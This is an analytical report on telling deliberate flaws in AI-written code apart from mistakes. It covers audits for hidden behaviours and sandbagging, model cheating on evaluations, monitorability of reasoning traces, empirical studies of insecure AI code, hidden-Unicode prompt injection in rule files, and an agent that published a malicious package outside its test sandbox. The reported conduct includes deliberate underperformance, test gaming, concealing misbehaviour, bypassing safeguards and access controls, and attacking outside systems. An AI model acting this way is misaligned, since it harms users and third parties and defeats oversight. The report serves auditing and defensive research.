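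Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads in this way. One explanation is that the model already represents various characters, and training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

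Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the earlier training that made the model behave well. He compared a base coding model, a version trained to be a good assistant, and that assistant after further training on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions gave a harmful answer similar probabilities, while the assistant version gave it a much lower one.

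In one OpenAI experiment, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training showed no general misalignment until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad data, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. But this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on insecure code might have weakened that behavior.

Under either explanation, malicious answers would show that training had changed the model broadly, but not that the model wrote a particular jinja2 line to harm anyone.

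### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find out what it is. For an audit Anthropic held in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). However, the exercise included no innocent models built to mislead the auditors, so it provides little evidence of how often the teams would have made false accusations.

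The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, added such decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is close to the problem of the jinja2 line, because the auditors had to distinguish models that wouldn't give good answers from models that couldn't.

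A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which the red team had added as false leads. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It could prompt all five, examine their activations and compare them with a weaker model that it knew was not sandbagging.

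The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and the added option of fine-tuning the models, it judged two correctly.

The most useful technique was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor could similarly fine-tune an open-weight coding assistant on one secure Flask page and see whether it then escapes text on other pages. If it did, the model must already have been able to escape text. That wouldn't show the flaw was deliberate, though, because fine-tuning might remove a careless habit just as easily.

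With one blue team and so few models, the exercise can't give reliable error rates. The red team also trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that did reason about it might be easier to catch.

Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom discloses. Two of these behaviours are relevant to code. Some models write fixed answers to the test cases of an impossible problem and present them as a full solution, and others leave weaknesses in the functions that score another AI during its training. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right.

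The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, another model writes many text fragments, and the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine activations helped less, and they made the results slightly worse on average for the models with the strongest training against confession. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

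When the agent audited the model that wrote fixed answers to test cases, one tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Another tool altered the models' activations to make them more honest. The models then often confessed falsely to misbehaviour, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A confession is therefore not proof of intent, especially if the auditor forced it. The benchmark contains no innocent models, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse one.

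### Cheating on a test and sabotaging the work

In the blind audits, researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves. Evaluators also find bad behaviour that nobody meant to plant, and in 2026 much of it was cheating on tests.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI, in its own documentation, also acknowledges cheating.

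Sol cheated so often that the main result was meaningless. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

Gaming a test gets the model a better score, whereas sabotage harms the user or somebody else and may not improve the score. If the test for the Flask profile page checks only that a visitor called Anna sees her name, an assistant that games the test might return a fixed page that says "Anna", which is useless but quite secure. An assistant that sabotages the work would build a page that functions for everybody, switch off the escaping, and perhaps add a comment saying that the input is safe.

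An assistant might write the same insecure code to sabotage a project or to game a test. For example, if a login check is making a test fail, the assistant might disable it, which leaves the administrator's page open to everyone. To investigate the cause, the auditor can change the test so that disabling the check no longer helps. If the model was gaming the test, it should now leave the login check in place. If it still disables the check, gaming is a poor explanation, and an ordinary bad habit becomes the main alternative to sabotage.

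Still, cheating may make sabotage somewhat more likely. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, though no broad misalignment. METR also saw signs of concealment in incidents that OpenAI shared with it, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR cautions that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so a high rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

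### Sabotage tests of new models

A sabotage test can measure whether a model can sabotage its work or whether it tends to. If the tester asks for sabotage, success shows only that the model can do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports tests of this kind. When told to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

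To measure Astra's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, OpenAI had it work through its staff's coding tasks in a simulation and counted the flags for such behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 of the more serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database.

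These look more like shortcuts than attempts to do harm, but they would still make a customer's system less secure. They are also rare. At a rate of one flag in about 1,600 tasks, an auditor who ran 300 similar tasks would have an 83% chance of seeing none.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a simulation with fictional maintainers of open-source software. Socket reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on them; that is, it tried to tamper with software that other people would install.

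This result doesn't contradict the fall in flags from Sol to Astra, because the two tests put the model in different situations. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested but may not keep to the limits of its task in every setting.

An agent may attack an outsider only because that seems the quickest way to finish its task, so an attempted attack, even an unrequested one, doesn't show that Astra wanted to harm the maintainers. A tester could distinguish these motives by giving the agent an easy, permitted route to the same goal and seeing whether the attacks stop.

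### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is the closest thing an auditor has to a record of why the model wrote a line of code. If the model wrote that the username needs escaping, then gave a reason to leave the escaping out without a reviewer noticing, the trace would be far stronger evidence of a deliberate flaw than the code alone.

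Reasoning traces sometimes contain such admissions. Wang and colleagues used rewards to train the reasoning model o3-mini to give insecure code or bad advice. Before this training, its traces often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, but afterwards they sometimes mentioned other characters instead, such as a "bad boy persona". However, the researchers had trained the model to behave badly and knew what to look for.

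A mention of the flaw can also be innocent. If the trace contains "this is only a local demo, so escaping isn't necessary", the model has made a poor judgement without hiding it. An auditor needs to read the model's reason and check whether anything in the prompt supports it.

The absence of a mention is harder to interpret, especially with newer models. OpenAI tests how much incriminating information a trace contains when a model misbehaves, which it calls monitorability. The Stack quotes the documentation for Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both normally and with encouragement to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its own reasoning text better than Sol could. When encouraged to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without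 being detected.

OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade. But it still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the trace.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model runs its calculation through the same layers several times. Some of the safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model did most of its reasoning without writing it down.

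Limited access to a model's reasoning is another obstacle. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but ordinary customers of a hosted model often see only a summary, which may leave out the sentence that shows whether a flaw was deliberate.

METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported so much obvious misbehaviour by Sol, because this suggests that the company would notice worse things too. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would consider whether it had learned to hide them.

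### Combining the clues

None of these clues is strong enough alone, but several together can be. To combine them, an auditor needs to know how much more often each clue appears with deliberate flaws than with innocent ones:

factor = share of deliberate flaws that show the clue / share of innocent flaws that show it

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reasoning trace mentions 60% of deliberate flaws and 3% of innocent ones. A mention is then worth a factor of 20. Suppose also that 50% of deliberate flaws appear only under a particular condition, compared with 10% of innocent ones, which gives a factor of 5. If one repeated flaw in 1,000 is deliberate, the odds before looking at any clues are 1 to 999. If the clues are independent, the auditor multiplies the odds by both factors:

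odds of intent = (1 / 999) × 20 × 5 = 100 / 999

probability of intent = 100 / (100 + 999) = 9.1%

So a flaw that shows both clues still has about a 91% chance of being a mistake. A third independent clue, 10 times as common in deliberate flaws as in mistakes, would raise the chance that the flaw is deliberate from about 9% to about 50%.

As with a scanner, the result depends on the starting odds. If one such flaw in 20 were deliberate, the same two clues would put the probability that a flaw was deliberate at 84%.

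The result also depends on the clues being independent, which they often aren't. For example, a prompt that asks for a quick demo may make the model both skip the escaping and say so in its reasoning. Suppose the trace mentions 30% of innocent flaws tied to a condition, instead of 3%. A mention then multiplies the odds of intent by only 2 (60% divided by 30%), and the probability of intent falls to 1%.

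The same calculation shows how much evidence an auditor loses when traces mention fewer deliberate flaws. If traces mentioned only 15% of them instead of 60%, a mention would multiply the odds of intent by 5 instead of 20, and the two clues together would give a 2.4% probability of intent. In the original example, a trace that doesn't mention the flaw is mildly reassuring, because it multiplies the odds of intent by 0.41 (40% divided by 97%). With the less informative traces, it would multiply them by 0.88, barely changing them.

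Real factors have to come from experiments that include both guilty and innocent models. In the first phase of the UK AI Security Institute's audit, the blue team accused one of two sandbagging models and all three innocent ones. Taken literally, these results give an accusation from that team a factor of 0.5, which would halve the odds that the accused model was sandbagging. Five models are far too few to rely on that number, but a larger audit could replace the invented factors with measured ones if its innocent models were coding models with ordinary bad habits.

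## Observations of AI-written code in use

Data from real use show what developers ask an assistant for, how much of its code they keep and how long flaws stay in that code. In an experiment, researchers choose the tasks, the model and the wording of the prompts. A large collection of real-use data may also contain prompts that no tester would have thought of.

These data are harder to interpret than benchmark results, though. A public repository may not record who wrote a line, and a developer may have repaired it since. Benchmark testers know which model wrote each line and give every model the same tasks.

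AI assistants may also have been used for easier work than people did themselves. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of commits to 1,000 leading GitHub repositories, found AI-written code mostly in tests, documentation and code that connects other components. People still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings.

An assistant can do worse than people on both security-sensitive and routine functions and still have a lower overall flaw rate. In an invented example, an assistant leaves flaws in 12% of security-sensitive functions and 2% of routine ones, while people leave them in 10% and 1%. If a tenth of the assistant's functions are security-sensitive, compared with half of those people write, its overall rate is 3% and theirs is 5.5%.

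### Code from real conversations

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of authorship by taking code directly from the chat logs in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They found 82,843 conversations in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written code.

For most types of flaw, they scanned the code with the static analyser OpenGrep, using 648 rules that match known insecure patterns. They used separate tools for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

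| Type of flaw | What they examined | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions that an attacker can make extremely slow | 1,203 expressions | 29% |
| Weak hashing or encryption | 264 conversations | About 20% |
| Risky memory functions | C and C++ programs | 15% |
| Loading untrusted data as program objects | Java programs that load such data | 11% |
| SQL injection | 970 conversations | 4% or 6% |
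| Predictable random numbers used for security | 3,032 conversations | About 0.5% |

The SQL figure is uncertain because the paper gives 3.93%, but 61 flagged conversations out of 970 would be 6.3%. Each rate covers only code that uses the relevant feature. Overall, OpenGrep flagged 1,562 conversations, which is 2% or 3% of those with code, depending on which of the paper's two totals is right. This is far below typical benchmark rates, partly because benchmarks concentrate on risky tasks.

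Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that 285 of the 1,984 Python packages in ChatGPT's answers did not exist. They needed a separate check to find this, because OpenGrep's rules did not detect it. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for developers to install it. In the English conversations the researchers read, no user suspected that the package did not exist.

The researchers also tested whether better prompts would help newer models. They gave five models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba 1,126 requests that had originally led to flagged code. Each request came in four versions: plain, with an instruction to act as a security researcher, with a general warning about a security issue, and with OpenGrep's findings from the original code.

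Including OpenGrep's findings in the prompt gave the lowest risk scores for most models. However, the score measures the average severity of the flaws, not their number, with 5 points for a serious flaw, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a minor one. Code with two serious flaws and eight minor ones scores 1.8, and fixing all eight minor ones would raise the score to 5. The difference in severity between the plain prompt and the one with the findings was also not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt produces safer code than the other.

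Chat logs are useful for auditing a model because they contain its code before anyone edits it, but they don't show whether the user ran the code, repaired it or threw it away. Researchers have to look at repositories to find that out.

### Deciding which code is AI-written

The simplest way to find AI-written code is to look for developers who say they used AI. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments naming ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or two other tools. They assumed that the AI-written part began at the comment. CodeQL found a weakness in 12.1% of the 7,703 files they analysed. The rate was higher for Python, at 16–19% depending on the AI tool.

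Andročec reports that an earlier study by Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. That study used regular expressions to identify AI-written snippets, according to *Developers and Generative AI* (2026). The two studies used different scanners and selected code differently, so the later study's lower figure doesn't show that assistants improved. Developers who credit an assistant in a comment may also not be typical of those who use one.

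Newer studies often use Git records, which most developers use to track changes. Some assistants mark the commits (saved sets of changes) they help write. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched for assistants' account names, email addresses and co-author lines, and found 302,579 usable commits from five assistants in 6,299 fairly popular repositories.

Static analysers checked the code before and after each commit, and a problem counted as new only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. The analysers found new security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7%. One rule about building file paths accounted for 38% of the security issues, so the total depends heavily on how reliable that rule is.

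The AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of all the problems they introduced, including minor style problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones because they had no reliable way to identify code written without AI.

Signatures are fairly good evidence that an assistant took part. When Liu and colleagues tried to check 100 commits by hand, they confirmed 99 and could not check the other because its repository had disappeared. But a commit can mix human and AI-written lines, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that Git records are self-declared. A project's instruction file for an assistant is even weaker evidence because it doesn't show who wrote any particular line.

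AI-written code that isn't labelled as such is a bigger problem. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to identify 850,157 Claude Code commits. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 3.3% of them. In an earlier snapshot, GitHub Copilot's configuration files appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of Copilot.

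The detection method also affects what kind of work an assistant seems to do. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents detected through pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject) appeared mostly to build features, while those detected through commits appeared mostly to do maintenance. This is a reason not to rank assistants on repository data. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude's commits had more than twice as many security issues on average as Copilot's, but Claude's commits may have been larger or involved riskier work.

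Classifiers can use style to look for AI-written code that isn't labelled as such, but they make mistakes. The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) had an F1 score of 97.2% when identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request, but telling an agent's code from a person's is a different problem.

"AI Code in the Wild" used a classifier to separate AI-written from human code and found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. A shared model with an insecure habit would produce this pattern, but so could people copying the same tutorials.

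### A comparison line by line

Session logs give the most detailed record of authorship. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records what a coding agent does and which committed lines it wrote. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced reached a commit. The rest was code that the agent rewrote or a person changed or deleted.

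Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep before and after each commit. They counted 0.47 new security findings per 1,000 added lines where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 0.15 where people and agents both wrote code, and 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

This is better evidence than a study with no human comparison, but it doesn't show that the agents caused the gap of nearly four to one. People may let an agent write everything when they are building a quick prototype or don't know the language well. The developers were volunteers with public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool.

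The published rates also suggest a problem with measuring findings per line. The rate for all commits was 0.13, very close to the human rate. If that is an average over all added lines, commits written almost entirely by agents can account for at most about 6% of the lines, even though agents wrote almost all the code in 41% of sessions. The human commits may therefore include very large files, such as copied libraries or data, which would lower their rate. Comparing functions of similar size and purpose would be fairer.

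### Tracing published vulnerabilities to their source

Scanner findings may be harmless, so some researchers start from confirmed vulnerabilities instead. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for AI-written code behind the product vulnerabilities listed in public databases such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

Vibe Security Radar starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability, uses Git's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that commit for signatures from 40 AI tools. A language model then assesses whether the commit caused the vulnerability. Both the history search and the language model can be wrong, according to the site.

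By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. One was a cross-site scripting flaw in a menu, the same type of weakness as the jinja2 line. The tracker had scanned 46,831 security advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, so the 78 cases are about 0.7% of the traceable advisories. The true share could be much higher, because the method can't detect an assistant that leaves no signature.

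Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported six vulnerabilities in AI-generated code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code, more signed commits or closer inspection of a few projects could alone explain this rise, even if assistants made mistakes just as often as before. Of the ten most recent cases on the tracker's March page, five were in the same project, OpenClaw. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how much AI-written code was at risk, and for how long.

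### Do people notice the flaws?

In a 2023 experiment, Perry and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model with the same name as the current coding agent. These participants wrote less secure code than the control group but were more confident in it. Schreiber and Tippe note that in another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, people with an assistant wrote more secure code. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since a current agent may write a whole feature while the developer does something else.

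More recent evidence suggests that many users don't look for security flaws unless prompted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants found security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the assistant's code for updating a profile took the user's ID from the submitted data instead of the login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns. The remaining 12 either did no security review or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

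Chat logs show a similar lack of attention. Khanmohammadi and colleagues classified users' messages in 1,214 English conversations with flagged code and found only six follow-up requests about secure coding. Their automatic classifier may have missed some, and users could have reviewed the code elsewhere.

Flaws also get past the maintainers who review pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that Semgrep found 29 cases of path traversal, which can expose private files, in accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, and no issues in the rejected ones. The maintainers evidently rejected code for other reasons, though some of Semgrep's findings may have been false alarms.

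Automated review doesn't necessarily catch insecure code. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave Copilot's review feature code samples with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and commented mostly on style and spelling. Newer versions may do better.

These studies show that people and tools miss flaws in AI-written code, but not that they miss more than they would in human-written code. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same flawed function, telling half that a colleague wrote it and half that an assistant did, and comparing how many in each group notice the flaw.

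### Watching a team's own repositories

A development team can collect better data about its own code than an outsider can, because it can record authorship from the start. Claude Code already adds a co-author line that identifies the model, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). A team could add its own lines to each commit:

```
AI-Model: example-model-4.2
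AI-Harness: example-editor-1.9.3
AI-Rules: 7f3a9c2
```

The last line identifies the exact version of the team's rule files. The team often can't see the vendor's system prompt, so it has to use the harness version and the date as a proxy. The team should also save the assistant's original code, since developers may fix flaws before committing it.

Each week, the team scans the new AI-written functions with the same analyser, rules and settings. It then plots the share of functions with at least one finding. Suppose that this share averaged 5% over ten normal weeks, and that the assistant writes 400 functions a week. The team sets the alarm three standard errors above the average:

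standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0109

alarm level = 0.05 + 3 × 0.0109 = 0.083

The alarm level is about 8.3%, so the team investigates if the scanner flags 34 or more of the 400 functions, compared with the usual 20. If the functions were independent and nothing had changed, the count would reach 34 about once in nine years.

The price of so few false alarms is that the chart can miss small changes. Combining four weeks of data lowers the alarm level to 6.6% and makes moderate changes much easier to detect:

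| True rate after the change | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of an alarm from four combined weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 14% |
| 8% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 86% | Over 99% |

The alarm level depends on the number of functions, so the team has to recalculate it every week. With only 100 functions, it would be 11.5%. Functions from the same commit also tend to share flaws, which makes the rate vary more than the formula predicts. If the normal weeks varied by much more than one standard error, the team should base the alarm level on that wider spread.

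An alarm shows that the rate has probably changed, but the model may not be responsible. The team can check the main alternatives separately:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Developers are giving the assistant riskier tasks | Compare the rates for each type of task with the rates in normal weeks |
| The scanner has new rules | Scan the saved code from normal weeks again with the new rules |
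| The system prompt or a rule file has changed | Run the same requests with the old and new text on the same model version |
| Developers are repairing fewer flaws | Compare the assistant's original code with the committed code |
| Developers are tagging different code | Compare the tags with the assistant's usage logs |

A fixed set of requests makes these checks easier. The team runs the set every week in a copy of the same project, with fresh sessions and no stored memories. If these requests also start to produce more flaws, a change in developers' tasks can't explain the increase. If they don't, the new tasks or the project's files become more likely causes. The requests should go through the product the developers use, because Anthropic's faults in spring 2026 affected Claude Code but not the API.

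Scanning some human-written code in the same way gives another comparison. If its rate of flagged flaws rises at the same time as the rate for AI-written code, the cause is more likely to be a change in the scanner or the type of work than a change in the assistant.

The team should also plot each client or project separately. If ten of the 400 functions are for one client, and the vulnerability rate for that client jumps from 5% to 80%, the overall rate would rise only to about 6.9%, below the alarm level. Eight flagged functions out of ten would stand out on the client's own chart. With so few functions, the team should calculate the exact probability instead of using the standard error, and allow for the number of clients it is watching.

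## Reported cases of unrequested or malicious content

A scanner detects only the flaws it has rules for, so the number it reports can stay the same when an assistant adds an advertisement, a hidden instruction or a reference to a package that doesn't exist. In several documented cases, the unrequested content came from the software or files around the model rather than the model itself.

### Content added by the product

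In July 2025 an attacker tampered with the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker's code ran Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process then included that code in version 1.84.0. The code reached users' machines, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0.

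Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July. AWS first acknowledged the attack on 23 July, after the attacker had contacted the news site 404 Media, according to BeyondMachines. In its first notice, AWS wrote only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. It later revised the notice to say that the malicious code had been released with the extension.

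It is still unclear how the attacker got in. CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to have received administrator permissions through a pull request from a new account. However, the security researcher Michael Bargury found no trace of that request in GitHub's event logs. AWS's notice doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the token.

Testing the model would not have found this prompt, because it was in the extension. A reviewer who compared the source code of 1.84.0 with that of the previous version would have seen a new function that ran the assistant with a fixed prompt. An extension can have a good reason to do that, such as summarising a project when it opens, so the reviewer would also have had to read the prompt.

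GitHub Copilot's advertisements also seem to have come from the product. On 30 March 2026 the developer Zach Manson published a screenshot of a pull request in which Copilot was supposed to correct typos but also added a tip recommending Raycast, a productivity tool, with a link. heise reports that a GitHub search found the same tip in about 11,000 pull requests, and mentions a hidden HTML comment reading "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". A model writing freely would probably have varied its wording, so the repetition and the hidden comment both suggest a template.

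According to TechRadar's *'This is horrific': GitHub kills Copilot pull-request ads after user backlash*, GitHub said that a programming error had put a "product tip" in the wrong place and that it had no plans to run advertisements. GitHub disabled the tips in pull requests. Raycast had apparently not commissioned the tip recommending it. GitHub also called the tips a wrong judgement call, which is hard to reconcile with a simple bug, so outsiders can't tell how much was accidental.

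The tips appeared in the text of pull requests, not in the code, and GitHub's own software evidently inserted them, so they are not a verified example of a model adding an easter egg (a joke or message hidden in a program). To verify an easter egg, an auditor would need the assistant's original output, since a developer could have added the joke later, and would then need to get similar messages from the model on its own. A single playful comment is weak evidence of anything, because programmers write many of them and models learn from their code.

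### Instructions that people can't see

Unrequested content can also come from project files. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that hides instructions in a rule file using invisible Unicode characters. Researchers at the security company Pillar demonstrated it in March 2025. SC Media reports that when the researchers asked Copilot and Cursor for a web page, both assistants followed hidden instructions to add a script from an outside source and not to mention it in their replies.

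The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not that anyone has used it against real developers. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises users to open such files in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check that they are necessary.

In October 2025, AWS acknowledged a related problem in two of its coding tools, where invisible characters could disguise commands (*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, 2025). The attack worked only if a chat session was open and someone deliberately accessed a malicious file.

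An auditor can search for many of these characters with a few lines of Python:

```python
import unicodedata

with open("rules.md", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    for number, line in enumerate(f, 1):
        for char in line:
            if unicodedata.category(char) == "Cf":
                print(number, f"U+{ord(char):04X}")
```

This prints the line number and code point of every character in the category "Cf", which covers most invisible formatting characters. It misses some other invisible characters that can carry hidden data, such as variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of a symbol.

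Many results will be harmless. Some emoji join several symbols with an invisible character, Persian uses an invisible character to separate letters, and some editors put an invisible mark at the start of a file. A run of 300 invisible characters in an English rule file is harder to explain.

### Package names that models invent

An assistant may tell a developer to install a package that has never existed. This is usually a mistake, because the model produces a name that sounds right without checking whether the package exists. It can look planted, especially if the same name keeps coming back.

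Spracklen and colleagues carried out an early large study of invented package names. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), it covered 16 models, which made over a million package recommendations in response to about 40,000 programming questions. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) adds that the rate of invented names depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

More recent measurements also vary widely. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended did not exist. Some of the models were very small, and nearly half the packages from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen were invented (48,330 of 100,896). A leading assistant may do much better, since the rate was only about 14% even in the older ChatGPT conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied.

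In Go, a package's name is usually a web address, so a model has more to get right. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses that models generated for Go packages were invented.

A checker that looks up every name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, may wrongly report some standard library modules as missing, because these come with Python and don't have to be installed. In the test of eight models, this mistake would have raised the apparent rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

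The same study tested seven ways to reduce the number of invented names. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, worked best, cutting the rate for Python to 11.5%. Three of the other methods increased that rate.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) proposes asking the model to confirm that each package exists and then to rewrite the code using only the confirmed ones. Looking the names up in the registry is more reliable, because the model may repeat its mistake. The paper also tested a simpler prompt, which reduced the number of packages GPT-4o-mini recommended from 1,925 to 1,398. Such a prompt could reduce the number of invented names just because the model recommends fewer packages, so an auditor should report the percentage of names that are invented as well as the count.

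Even if a package exists, an attacker may have registered it because models often invent its name, so an auditor should check who published an unfamiliar package and when. If the package is only a week old and has no history, the model may have invented the name before anyone registered it.

A model repeatedly inventing the same package name is weak evidence that somebody poisoned it. An attacker would probably make the model recommend a malicious package that was already available, since an invented name is useless until somebody registers it. If several unrelated models invent the same name, an ordinary error is even more likely.

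### A malicious package published by an agent

In 2026 an AI agent registered a missing package name itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's system. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

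Mythos 5 found a document that told the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a PyPI account, published malicious code under that name and waited for the target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the code before PyPI's security systems removed the package, about an hour after it appeared. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

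PyPI's check limited the damage, but Anthropic did not learn what had happened until it reviewed 141,006 old test runs. It started this review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The review missed some relevant records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

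In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to failures in the test environment. It withdrew that explanation in September because of experiments with the records of the run. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run one at a time, and they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

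Anthropic also restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%. When told plainly that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original upload, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

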